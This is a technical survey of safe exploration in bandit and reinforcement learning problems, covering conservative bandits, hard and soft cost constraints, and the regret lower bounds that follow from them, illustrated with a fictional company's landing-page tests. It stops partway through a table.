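# The performance cost of keeping an agent safe while it learns: lower bounds and measurements

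## What is lost when a learner must stay safe, and how the loss is measured

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error while respecting a safety limit. A learner that must respect the limit usually collects less reward than an unrestricted one, or needs more data to reach a result of the same quality. Researchers have proved lower bounds on the lost reward or extra data for several mathematical settings.

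*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns a little money from every click on its landing page. The manager suspects that another page would earn more, but can only find out by showing untested pages to real visitors. Zonlex cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its present revenue at any point.

Without the revenue condition, this is a multi-armed bandit problem. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which a learner has K actions and T rounds. In each round it picks one action and observes a reward drawn at random from that action's fixed distribution. It observes nothing about the other actions, so it has to explore by sometimes trying an action of uncertain value when another looks better so far. A policy is a rule for choosing, such as "always page B", "page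 A on phones and page B on desktops", or a weighted coin flip between the two pages.

Regret is the total reward a learner loses over a run compared with the best allowed choice, known only in hindsight. Write M for the mean reward of the best page and m(t) for the mean reward of the page that the learner shows in round t. Regret after T rounds is then

R(T) = M·T − (m(1) + m(2) + … + m(T)).

If a learner never settles on the best page, its regret grows in proportion to T. A good learner's regret grows no faster than about √(KT), even on the hardest problems, so its average loss per visitor shrinks towards zero. Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs to find a policy within a stated error of the best one. It does not count the reward lost along the way, and it suits cases where the main constraint is data.

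### The lasting cost and the learning cost

Suppose Zonlex must also keep complaints to at most 2 per 1,000 visitors on every page it shows. It has three pages and expects 100,000 visitors.

| Page | Clicks per 100 visitors | Complaints per 1,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| A (present page) | 5 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1.5 |
| C | 8 | 6 |

Page C would bring 8,000 clicks, but it breaks the rule. Page B, the best safe choice, would bring 6,000. The difference of 2,000 clicks is the lasting loss, which is the difference in reward between the best policy without the constraint and the best safe policy, and it remains however much the agent learns.

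The learner does not know the table when it starts. Suppose it ends with 5,700 clicks, so its regret against page B is 300. Of those 300 clicks, say 180 are lost to ordinary exploration, because even a learner that knew from the start which pages were safe would lose them while comparing A with B. The other 120 are the learning cost, the extra loss from having to stay safe while finding the best safe policy.

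With ten times as many visitors, the lasting loss grows tenfold, from 2,000 to 20,000 clicks, while regret that grows with the square root of T rises only from 300 to about 950.

Most of the theory measures regret against the best safe policy. Zuo and Stradi (2026) define it that way in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, and *Safety by Design* (2026) describes the optimal safe action as the typical benchmark in earlier work on limits that apply in every round. This regret includes the reward lost while the agent learns, but not the reward that the constraint rules out even after learning. A proven bound on regret can therefore be tiny even when the constraint rules out most of the reward the system could have earned.

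An unsafe action can earn more than the best safe one, so a learner that breaks the safety rule could have negative regret. In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) count only the rounds in which the learner earns less than the best safe action would, so that gains from breaking the rule cannot cancel losses in other rounds.

### Four kinds of requirement

Zonlex's revenue condition is a floor on cumulative reward. Total earnings must stay above 90% of what the present page would have earned, so a surplus from good days can cover an experiment that goes badly. Wu and colleagues call this setting a conservative bandit. The floor's cost is all learning cost, with no lasting cost, because the page that earns most also satisfies the floor.

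The complaints rule limits each action, so the learner cannot, as Gangrade and Saligrama put it, "bank" safety by playing cautiously in one round in order to take more risk in another. Dosage limits in radiation therapy work the same way, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) rates such limits as significantly harder to handle than limits on long-run cost.

A limit on expected cost over an episode is looser. An episode is one complete run of a task with several steps, such as a robot's delivery trip. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and a second quantity whose average must stay within a limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that this does not guarantee that every run stays within the limit. For example, a robot that averages 1 unit of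 damage per trip may do none on nine trips and 10 units on the tenth. *Safety by Design* uses a stricter limit, which bounds, with high probability, the cost that actually occurs, so rare bad outcomes count.

Applying a safety rule to an average also reduces the lasting loss. If Zonlex's complaints rule applied to the average across all visitors instead of to each page, the company could show page C to one visitor in nine and page B to the rest. Complaints would average exactly 2 per 1,000, and clicks would rise from 6,000 to about 6,222.

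Avoiding irreversible harm is a different kind of requirement, because no later reward makes up for the mistake. A bandit learner finds out that an action is bad by taking it, and here taking it even once may do irreversible harm. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that such an agent can do no better than guess, and that any meaningful regret guarantee requires a further assumption, such as that the agent has a safe fallback action.

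### Hard and soft constraints

Any of these limits can be hard or soft during learning. A hard constraint must hold, with high probability, in every round, and the designer chooses the small allowed probability of failure in advance. A soft constraint may be broken, provided total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that violations become rare in the long run. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses "soft" for a limit on expected cost and "hard" for a limit set at the lowest cost any run can have.

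Gangrade and Saligrama note that a learner can avoid every violation of a hard constraint only if it already has a safe action. Without one, its first choice may break the limit. This safe action or policy is the baseline, and its safety margin, the distance by which it stays inside the limit, determines how much the learner can explore.

Suppose the rule limits complaints to an average of 2 per 1,000 visitors. Page A draws 1 per 1,000, and an untested page might, for all the learner knows, draw 6. The learner can then show the untested page to one visitor in five, because the average is at worst 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. If page A drew 1.9 complaints, the learner could show the untested page to only about one visitor in 41. It would collect data on that page at about an eighth of the speed and spend nearly all its time on page A, which may be mediocre.

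A baseline may have a small safety margin even when much safer policies exist. The Slater constant, ζ, is the largest safety margin that any policy attains. The learner usually does not know ζ at the start.

### Two environments that look alike

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can lose less than a stated amount on every problem in a class. The usual proof constructs two environments that produce nearly the same observations but call for different behaviour. Until the learner has enough data to tell them apart, it must behave in much the same way in both, so it behaves wrongly in at least one.

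An example with two coins shows how much data this takes. One coin is fair, the other lands heads with probability 1/2 + g, and we must work out which one was tossed n times. The biased coin gives on average gn more heads than the fair one, while chance scatters the number of heads by about √n/2 around its average. This difference exceeds the scatter only when n is greater than 1/(4g²), which is 25 tosses for g = 0.1 and 2,500 for g = 0.01. Being right 99 times in 100, whichever coin it is, takes about 5.4/g² tosses, so making g ten times smaller raises the number a hundredfold, from roughly 540 to 54,000.

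That calculation covers only rules that count heads, but Slivkins gives a proof that covers every decision rule. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For small g, one toss contributes at most 8g² to the divergence between the coins, and independent tosses add up, so n tosses contribute at most 8ng². Pinsker's inequality then implies that the probability of any event differs between the two coins by at most 2g√n. A rule that is right 99% of the time on either coin answers *biased* with probability at least 0.99 for the biased coin and at most 0.01 for the fair one, a difference of at least 0.98. With 1/(16g²) tosses or fewer, the difference cannot exceed one half, so no rule can be that accurate.

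To get a regret bound from this, let the coins be pages and let g be about 1/√T. Even all T visitors are then too few to determine which page is better. In one of the two environments, the learner shows the wrong page to a sizeable share of visitors and loses g each time, so its total loss is about T × 1/√T = √T. With K pages, the bound becomes √(KT). *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) applies the same argument to problems in which A of the K actions are equally good, and gets √(KT/A).

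Adding a safety constraint raises the bound by limiting how often the learner may try informative actions. Zuo and Stradi prove this with three actions and a hard limit on expected cost. The baseline action is safe by a margin d but earns less than the other two. In one environment, the first of those two is safe by the wide margin ζ and the second breaks the limit; in the other environment, they swap places. A learner that must be safe in both environments can choose the two promising actions only about d/ζ of the time, because the baseline's slack of d has to cover an overshoot of order ζ. Each try yields information of order ζ², as with the coins. The learner therefore gains information at a rate of about (d/ζ) × ζ² = dζ per round and must stay near the baseline for about 1/(dζ) rounds.

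Up to constant factors, a learner free to try the promising actions every round would need about 100 rounds when ζ = 0.1. A learner under the safety constraint would need about 1,000 rounds with a baseline margin of d = 0.01, and about 10,000 with d = 0.001. It needs more rounds because it can try the promising actions less often, not because the environments are harder to tell apart.

In a second pair of environments, the loss continues for the whole run. A high-reward action is exactly at the limit in one environment and about 1/√T above it in the other. To be safe in both, the learner must choose poorer actions with probability about 1/(ζ√T) in every round, and over T rounds the loss adds up to √T/ζ. The full lower bound is of order √T/ζ + 1/(dζ). Zuo and Stradi also give an algorithm whose regret matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

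### What a worst-case bound leaves open

Under such a theorem, every algorithm has some problem on which it loses at least the stated amount. Slivkins notes that the algorithm could still have low regret on many or most other problems. The hard problem is also built to fit the horizon, with a gap between pages that shrinks as T grows, whereas the gap between real pages doesn't depend on how long a company plans to run the experiment. On a fixed problem, the regret of good algorithms grows only as log T divided by the gap. For two pages that differ by 0.1 and a million visitors, √(KT) is about 1,400, while (log T)/0.1 is about 140, again ignoring constants.

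The performance lost to safety likewise varies from problem to problem. Wu and colleagues argue that their problem-dependent penalty is more informative than the worst case, because even a very strict performance floor causes little loss when the default action is close to the best one and most alternatives are clearly worse.

A constraint can even make part of the learning easier. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks of several steps with a soft limit on the cost of each step. Ruling out unsafe actions can remove the random branches that made rewards noisy, so the learner needs fewer trials to find the best safe policy. But the learner must also find out which actions are unsafe. Excluding an action whose cost exceeds the limit by 0.1 takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 tries. If the action is harmless in itself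 but leads, once in 50 tries, to a state whose only action exceeds the limit by 0.1, excluding it takes on the order of 50 × 100 = 5,000 tries. Zuo and colleagues prove that some tries of this kind are needed even when the rewards of safe policies do not vary.

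## Earning at least a fixed share of a known default

Zonlex's revenue condition protects clicks, the same quantity the learner is trying to increase. Wu and colleagues give the learner K untested actions and one default action, whose mean reward μ0 the company knows from long use. At every round t, the learner's total expected reward so far must be at least (1 − α)·μ0·t. Here α is the share of the default's earnings that the company is willing to risk, which is 0.1 for Zonlex.

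Wu and colleagues call the amount by which earnings exceed this floor the budget. Each round on the default adds αμ0 to the budget. For every 100 visitors, page A brings 5 clicks and the floor rises by 4.5, so each visitor to page A adds 0.005 clicks. A visitor to a page that gets no clicks removes 0.045, so nine visitors to page A offset one visitor to that page. Page B, with 6 clicks per 100 visitors, adds 0.015 per visitor, three times as much as page A. A learner that finds a better page can therefore use the extra clicks to offset losses from the rest of its exploration.

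### Saving everything first, or saving as needed

The simplest safe algorithm, BudgetFirst, plays the default until it has saved enough budget to cover the most an ordinary bandit algorithm could lose, then runs that algorithm without further checks. That loss is at most about √(Kn) over n rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. Saving enough to cover it takes about √(Kn)/(αμ0) rounds, and each of them may lose a fixed amount compared with the best action, so the floor multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ0). With K = 10, n = 10,000, μ0 = 0.5 and α = 10%, the learner plays the default for about 6,300 of the 10,000 rounds before it starts exploring. At α = 1% it would need about 63,000 rounds, so it would never explore.

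Conservative UCB starts exploring as soon as the budget covers the next try, and goes back to the default when the budget runs low. It builds on UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm that keeps an interval around each action's average reward and plays the action whose interval reaches highest. After s tries the interval extends √(ψ/s) either side of the average, with ψ = 2·log(Ks³/δ). This width makes all the intervals correct in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Each round then has four steps:

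1. Compute the interval for every untested action. The default's interval is the single point μ0.
2. Find the action J whose interval reaches highest.
3. Work out a pessimistic budget. Value every past play at the lower end of that action's current interval, add the lower end for J, and subtract the floor, (1 − α)·μ0·t.
4. Play J if the result is zero or more, and the default otherwise.

At α = 10%, the learner plays the default for nine rounds and tries something new in the tenth. It calculates its pessimistic budget by valuing past plays with the current confidence intervals, so the budget also rises when the learner finds that an earlier action was better than it had to assume.

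The regret bound comes from counting default rounds. Let Δ0 be the amount by which the default's mean falls short of the best action's, and let L be the value of ψ at s = n, which grows only as log n. Wu and colleagues show that each untested action removes at most about 12L/Δ0 from the pessimistic budget. The K actions together remove at most about 12KL/Δ0, which the learner can replace with about 12KL/(Δ0αμ0) default rounds. Each of those rounds loses Δ0, so their total loss is at most of order KL/(αμ0). Total regret is of order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ0), so the floor adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it. If the learner has to estimate μ0, the bound has the same order, with a leading constant of 7 instead of 6.

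### The least that any algorithm must lose

Wu and colleagues also prove that some such penalty is unavoidable. Take any algorithm whose expected total reward after n rounds is at least (1 − α)·μ0·n, whatever the means of the untested actions. On some problem its expected regret is at least

max{ K/((16e + 8)αμ0), √(Kn)/√(16e + 8) },

where e ≈ 2.718. The theorem assumes normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and means between 0 and 1. It also requires both μ0 and 1 − μ0 to be at least max{1/(2√α), √(e + 1/2)}·√(K/n), which leaves room above and below the default for the means that the proof uses. For K = 10, n = 10,000 and μ0 = 0.5, the condition holds whenever α is at least 0.1%.

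| α | Total shortfall the floor allows | Safety term | Ordinary exploration term | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 4 | 44 | 44 |
| 1% | 50 | 39 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 78 | 44 | 78 |
| 0.2% | 10 | 194 | 44 | 194 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 388 | 44 | 388 |

The safety term is larger than the ordinary one only when α is below about 0.9%. Above that, the floor does not raise the lower bound.

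The row for 0.2% shows how the proof works. In the starting environment, the default earns 0.5 and all ten alternatives earn 0.25. In each of ten variants, one alternative earns 0.75 instead. The floor allows a total shortfall of 10 over the run. Each try of an alternative in the starting environment earns 0.25 less than the default, so the learner can make at most 40 tries, or four per alternative. An algorithm with low regret in all ten variants would need more than that, because the noise in a single reward is much larger than the difference between 0.25 and 0.75. There is therefore a variant in which the learner misses the better action too often. Missing it for the whole run would lose 0.25 × 10,000 = 2,500, and the proof guarantees an expected loss of at least 194, about a thirteenth of that.

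This argument uses the floor only in the last round, so a company that checked its earnings only at the end would face the same worst-case bound as one that checked after every visitor.

### How much saving is enough

Conservative UCB's bound on the safety penalty contains log n, so it keeps rising slowly as the run gets longer. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) proves a bound that stops growing. Its setting is closer to personalised advertising. Each combination of user and advertisement is described by d numbers, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The default is the company's existing strategy, which may choose different advertisements for different users. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights and picks the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It plays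 that action only if the floor would hold under the least favourable weights in the set, and otherwise follows the existing strategy.

The penalty stops growing because exploration loses reward ever more slowly. After m exploratory rounds, a good learner has lost at most about c√m compared with the best action, where c is √K for K separate actions and d in the linear setting. The best action itself exceeds the floor by Δ0 + αμ0 per round. Exploration has therefore pushed the learner below the floor by at most

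c√m − (Δ0 + αμ0)·m.

This amount rises to a peak of c²/(4(Δ0 + αμ0)), then falls below zero and stays there. The default rounds only have to cover the peak. Again leaving out constants and logarithms, with K = 10, μ0 = 0.5, Δ0 = 0.1 and α = 10%, the peak is about 17 units of reward after 111 exploratory rounds, and about 330 default rounds cover it.

BudgetFirst saved for about 6,300 rounds in the same problem because Wu and colleagues had it save enough to cover the loss of the whole run. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) show in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm can save first and still have the smallest possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, if it saves only enough for the peak and then explores freely. The algorithm needs to know Δ0 in advance to work out the peak. When Δ0 is unknown, a learner that checks a pessimistic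 budget every round, as Conservative UCB does, achieves a bound of the same order.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound. Suppose that every unrestricted algorithm loses at least c√n on some problem. A conservative algorithm may play the default at least c²/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)) times and lose Δ0 each time. If it plays the default less often, its exploratory rounds still cause a shortfall of order c²/(αμ0 + Δ0), and only default rounds, at αμ0 each, can cover it. That again requires about c²/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)) of them. For K separate actions and a long enough run, regret is therefore at least of order

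√(Kn) + KΔ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)).

This method turns any existing lower bound into one that holds under the conservative constraint, so Yang and colleagues did not have to construct new hard environments for each setting. They obtained the first such bounds for linear bandits and reinforcement learning, and the linear-bandit bound matches the regret that Kazerouni and colleagues had already achieved.

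### A default that is already nearly the best

The safety term in this bound approaches zero as Δ0 does, unlike the earlier term K/(αμ0). In all of Wu and colleagues' hard problems, the gap between the default and the best action is large relative to αμ0, so the two terms agree up to a constant.

For K = 10, μ0 = 0.5 and α = 10%, the default's safety margin αμ0 is 0.05 per round. Ignoring constants, the new safety term is about 167 if the default falls 0.25 short of the best action, 100 if it falls 0.05 short, and 18 if it falls 0.005 short. The reduction is large only when the shortfall is well below the safety margin. A company that tolerates a loss of 0.2% has a margin of 0.001, so it would get a similar reduction only if its default fell short of the best action by a small fraction of 0.001.

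That is still a worst case over the untested actions. In Wu and colleagues' problem-dependent penalty, each action i contributes Δ0/max{Δi, Δ0 − Δi}, where Δi is that action's shortfall. Suppose one of ten untested actions is the best. If the default is 0.01 below it and the other nine are 0.2 below it, the contributions add up to 1.45. If the default is 0.2 below it and the other nine are 0.1 below it, they add up to 19, and the penalty is about 13 times as large. The penalty is smaller in the first case because the learner quickly discards the bad actions and loses only 0.01 in each round on the default.

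### What simulations found

Wu and colleagues simulated a default with mean 0.5, one better action at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs for each data point. With n = 10,000, Conservative UCB's regret rose above that of ordinary UCB as α approached zero. With α fixed at 10%, its regret came close to that of ordinary UCB as the run got longer. Not knowing μ0 made fairly little difference. They also ran Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm that meets the floor only at the end of the run. Its regret was much lower because it could explore early, but it broke the floor in early rounds. Meeting the floor at every round therefore increases regret in practice, although it does not change the worst-case bound.

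The proven guarantee is very loose for a problem of this size. At α = 10% and n = 10,000, the safety part of the bound exceeds 5,000, even with the tighter of Wu and colleagues' two interval formulas. A learner that played the default in every round would lose only 1,000.

Kazerouni and colleagues ran simulations with 100 actions, using the tenth-best as the default. The unrestricted algorithm fell below the floor in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small, while the conservative algorithm never did. The conservative algorithm also had lower regret per round at the very start, because the unrestricted one began by trying some very poor actions.

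Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, tested how much of the measured loss comes from the floor itself. They let one version of Conservative UCB check the floor using the true means, which a real learner wouldn't know. Its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB, while the standard version's regret was much higher. Most of the loss therefore came from pessimistic estimates of the budget, which kept the learner on the default longer than the floor required.

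Their algorithm differs from Conservative UCB in two ways. It estimates past earnings from the rewards it received, whose random errors partly cancel, instead of adding up the lower ends of many confidence intervals. And when UCB's first choice fails the safety check, the new algorithm plays the most promising action that passes, whereas Conservative UCB plays the default.

They tested this on 70 random problems with ten actions, α = 5% and a million rounds. Even on the problem where the new algorithm helped least, it cut regret by more than 51%. The better estimate alone cut it by 43% and the better choice of action alone by 12%. In a linear problem with 30 actions, the algorithm cut regret by 38%, nearly all of it through the choice of action, and matched the version that was given the true means. On a data set of joke ratings, where the learner had to learn a new user's taste at α = 1%,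 regret fell by more than half. These changes do not improve the order of the worst-case bound, which was already close to optimal for separate actions.

Garcelon and colleagues also relaxed the floor so that it applies only at regular checkpoints, such as a manager's review every few days. Between checkpoints the learner may fall below the floor, as long as switching to the default would bring the total back up to it by the next checkpoint. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the additional term in the regret bound disappears. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' lower bound, because a run with such long intervals is also long enough for ordinary exploration to add more regret than the safety requirement does. If a check could come at any moment, the learner has to meet the floor in every round.

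### Defaults that are whole policies

In some applications the learner doesn't see the situation in which it acts. In *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022) consider a system that uses a weather forecast to recommend seed to a farmer, with the farmer's usual choice as the default. They prove that the loss from being conservative still stays constant over time, and they test their algorithm on data from maize trials.

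In reinforcement learning, the default is a policy for a task of several steps, and a round is a complete episode. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presented algorithms with regret of order √n for this case. Yang and colleagues then showed how much reward a learner must lose to stay above the floor. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, c² in their bound is SAH³. A small task might have 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with a default that earns 5 per episode, a best policy that earns 6, and an α of 10%. The safety term is then about 107,000 units of reward, ignoring constants, compared with about 133 for the ten-action bandit with μ0 = 0.5 and Δ0 = 0.1. An unrestricted learner would lose that much over its first 142,000 episodes. The term doesn't grow with time, but a robot might never run long enough for it to become negligible.

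All of these floors apply to running totals, so a robot that had walked well for a week could fall over today without violating them. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the expected reward of every episode to stay above a threshold, so surplus reward from earlier episodes cannot make up for a bad one. At each step of an episode, the paper's algorithm, StepMix, follows the default with some probability and a more exploratory policy otherwise. It sets the probability so that even a pessimistic estimate of the episode's reward exceeds the threshold.

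The floor still adds a term instead of multiplying the regret. The term is of order SAH³Δ0/κ², where κ is the amount by which the default exceeds the threshold, and the lower bound is SAH³Δ0/(κ(κ + Δ0)). The ratio between the two is 1 + Δ0/κ, which grows as κ shrinks, although Li and colleagues describe the difference as a small constant factor. In the small task above, with κ = 0.5 and Δ0 = 1, the ratio is 3. With κ = 0.01 it would be 101, and it is unclear whether a floor on every episode must add that much more regret than the lower bound or whether a better algorithm exists. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) study floors on each round in the linear setting.

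A floor on reward is a milder constraint than a limit on a separate quantity such as damage. Under a reward floor, the best policy also exceeds the floor by the most, so the learner gets safer as it improves. Under a limit on a separate quantity, the loss from staying safe can keep growing for the whole run, as Zuo and Stradi's lower bound shows.

### Adversarial rewards and floors that allow almost no loss

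So far each action's rewards have come from a fixed distribution. Wu and colleagues also consider adversarial rewards, which may follow any sequence, with a default whose reward is always exactly μ0. The learner may then explore only if the rewards it has already received would keep it above the floor even if the next reward were zero. Wu and colleagues prove a penalty of order K/(αμ0)², up to logarithmic factors, instead of K/(αμ0). For K = 10, μ0 = 0.5 and α = 10%, that is 4,000 instead of 200.

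With fixed distributions, a default can delay the learner for that long only if it is close to the best action, so each default round loses little reward. Adversarial rewards can change over time, so the proof counts a full unit of loss for every round in which the learner might still need the default. Wu and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can do better.

When rewards are random, *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* also applies the floor to the reward actually received. The regret added by the floor does not grow with the length of the run.

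The floor severely harms performance when the total loss it allows stays constant however long the run is, which happens when α shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Wu and colleagues call the problem trivially hard in that case. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) cites a general form of the result: if a learner sees only the rewards of its own choices and may lose only a constant amount compared with one fixed default, its worst-case regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The difficulty comes from the limited feedback, because a learner that sees what every action would have earned, as investors see the prices of shares they didn't buy, can keep its loss against the default constant with almost no increase in regret.

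A default that already varies its actions also avoids the problem. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which the default chooses at random, with a positive probability for every action. Following the default then produces data about all the actions. The learner can therefore keep its expected loss against the default constant while its regret against the best action grows only at about the usual √n rate, even with adversarial rewards. If Zonlex already showed each of its pages to a small share of visitors, it could learn about them without earning less than it does now.

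In the opposite case, the learner can never play the default. In *SHPRR* (2026), the default is an existing policy, and the learner searches for the best action with a fixed budget for its total shortfall against that policy. Because it cannot rebuild the budget by playing the default, it has to find actions that earn more than the default before the budget runs out.

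## Keeping every single action below an unknown limit

Zonlex's complaints rule applies to each page separately, so neither extra clicks nor a week with few complaints on page A can make up for a page that draws too many.

The standard model of such a rule is the safe linear bandit. In each round the learner picks an action x, a list of d numbers such as the doses of several drugs. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights θ, and the expected cost is another weighted sum with unknown weights μ. The learner observes the reward and cost with random noise. It knows the limit τ, and with high probability every action it takes must have an expected cost of at most τ. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of an app whose notifications raise engagement but also lead some people to turn them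 off.

### Why the learner needs a safe action to start from

Pacchiano and colleagues give the learner a baseline action x0, with known reward r0 and known cost c0 strictly below τ, so that its first choice does not break the limit. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both stay safe in every round and keep its regret growing more slowly than T, even in simple bandit problems.

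The safety margin τ − c0 lets the learner move away from the baseline. Suppose Zonlex can add a special offer to page A and set its prominence anywhere from 0% to 100%, with clicks and complaints changing in proportion. Page A draws 1 complaint per 1,000 visitors without the offer, and the limit is 2. If the worst plausible figure at full prominence is 6, the learner can safely set the prominence to (2 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 20%. Once the data have lowered that figure to 3.5, it can raise the prominence to 40%, and at 2 it can raise it to 100%.

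Those first steps yield little information, because at 20% prominence the offer's effect on complaints is a fifth of its full size. If the noise stays the same, the learner needs 25 times as many visitors to measure the effect as it would at full prominence. If the rule applied only to the average, the learner could show the full offer to one visitor in five and would need only five times as many visitors.

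The learner doesn't need to know r0 and c0, as long as it knows that x0 is safe. In that case, it first plays x0 until it has a rough estimate of the margin. In a run of a million rounds, with noise of unit scale and a 1% chance of error, Pacchiano and colleagues' procedure takes between about 15,000 and 61,000 rounds if the margin is 0.1. If the margin is 0.01, it would take more than 1.5 million rounds, longer than the whole run.

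### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) gives an early algorithm that separates learning what is safe from earning reward. The learner first acts at random within a small set of actions that are safe whatever the weights are. It then chooses the most promising action among those that its data show to be safe. A first phase of N rounds loses reward in proportion to N and leaves an error of about 1/√N in the learner's estimate of the safe set. When the best action lies exactly at the limit, that error loses about T/√N over a run of T rounds. The two losses balance at N = T^(2/3), so regret is of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, ignoring constants. If the best action is inside the limit by a known amount, a much shorter first phase is enough and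 regret falls to order √T.

Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm seeks high reward while it explores. In each round it fits the weights to all past data and computes the highest plausible cost and the highest plausible reward of every available action. It discards every action whose highest plausible cost exceeds τ. It then plays the action with the highest plausible reward among those that remain, which always include x0.

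An ordinary optimistic algorithm has low regret because its estimate for the action it plays is at least the true reward of the best action. Here the estimate can fall below that reward, because the algorithm may have ruled out the best action as possibly unsafe. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the "regret of safety".

The best action is usually at the limit, so even a small error in its estimated cost is enough to exclude it. A floor on each action's reward avoids this problem. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) requires every action to earn at least a fixed share of what a baseline earns. The best action earns well above this floor, so the learner soon has enough data to confirm that it is safe, and uses the baseline only about log T times. The paper also adapts its method to the upper limit that Amani and colleagues studied,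 reducing the regret from order T^(2/3) to order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

Pacchiano and colleagues solve the problem by making the algorithm much more optimistic about reward than pessimistic about cost. Suppose the estimated cost of the best action could be wrong by C in either direction. Its highest plausible cost is then at most τ + 2C, so a blend with a share of at least (τ − c0)/(τ − c0 + 2C) of the best action, and the rest x0, passes the safety check. When C is small, this blend earns at most about 2C(1 − r0)/(τ − c0) less than the best action, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm has to add at least that much to its reward estimates, so it widens the reward intervals by a factor of

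1 + 2(1 − r0)/(τ − c0).

For r0 = 0.5, the factor is 11 when the margin τ − c0 is 0.1 and 101 when it is 0.01. The regret bound grows by the same factor. Up to logarithms, it is of order (1 + (1 − r0)/(τ − c0))·d√T, compared with d√T for an unrestricted learner. With several limits, the smallest margin replaces τ − c0.

Gangrade and Saligrama use a blend to choose the action, whereas the analysis above uses it only to prove the bound. Their algorithm, S-COLTS, adds a random vector to its estimated reward weights, subtracts the same vector from its estimated cost weights, and finds the action that would be best if these noisy weights were true. If that action might be unsafe, the algorithm scales it back towards the known safe action until even its highest plausible cost is within the limit. The noise gives the truly best action a constant chance of looking both safe and better than it is,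 which keeps the algorithm exploring.

S-COLTS has a high probability of never breaking the limit, and its regret is of order (1 + Δ/(τ − c0))·√(d³T), where Δ is how far the baseline's reward falls below that of the best safe action. The dependence on d is worse by a factor of √d, but each round requires solving only a linear optimisation problem. Most earlier hard-constraint methods choose the action by solving a problem that is NP-hard to solve exactly, so no efficient exact procedure is known or expected.

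### Good actions that stand alone

All of these methods approach a promising action gradually, so the actions in between must be available. Pacchiano and colleagues require the action set to be star-convex around x0, meaning that every point on the straight line from x0 to any available action is also available. Doses of a drug meet this condition if a doctor can prescribe any fraction of the full dose.

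Zonlex's three original pages include nothing halfway between A and B, and showing page A gives no information about complaints on page B. If the learner cannot rule out that page B draws 6 complaints per 1,000 visitors, it can never show that page, even though B actually draws 1.5 and earns more clicks. The learner loses 1 click per 100 visitors for as long as it runs, so its regret grows linearly. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem for separate actions when each has a hard limit.

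A gap in the available actions on the way to the best one has the same effect. If the special offer could be shown only at 0%, 50% or 100% prominence, the learner would be stuck at 0%, however much data it collected from page A, because 50% might draw 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 complaints.

Applying the limit to the expected cost of a random choice removes the obstacle. The learner can then show page B to a small share of visitors and page A to the rest. Under this looser rule, Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for K separate actions has regret of order (1 + (1 − r0)/(τ − c0))·√(KT). The rule suits a company that cares about its overall complaint rate, but it would not suit a hospital, where a low average does not protect the patient who gets the dangerous dose.

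### What any algorithm must lose

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm there are reward and cost weights with which its regret over T rounds is at least

max{ d√T/(8e²), (1 − r0)/(21(τ − c0)²) }.

The theorem assumes that τ, c0 and r0 are between 0 and 1, and that T is at least d − 1 and at least 168e/(1 − r0) times the bound.

For d = 5, T = 1,000,000 and r0 = 0.5, the first term is about 85. The safety term is about 2 at a margin of 0.1 and 238 at a margin of 0.01, and it is larger than the first term only when the margin is below about 0.017. At a margin of 0.001 the formula would give about 23,800, but the theorem doesn't apply to this run because it requires at least 21.7 million rounds at that margin.

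The proof uses actions that are blends of several ingredients, with the learner choosing the proportions. For r0 = 0.5 and a margin of 0.01, the ingredients that matter most are these:

| Ingredient | Reward | Cost in the first environment | Cost in the second environment |
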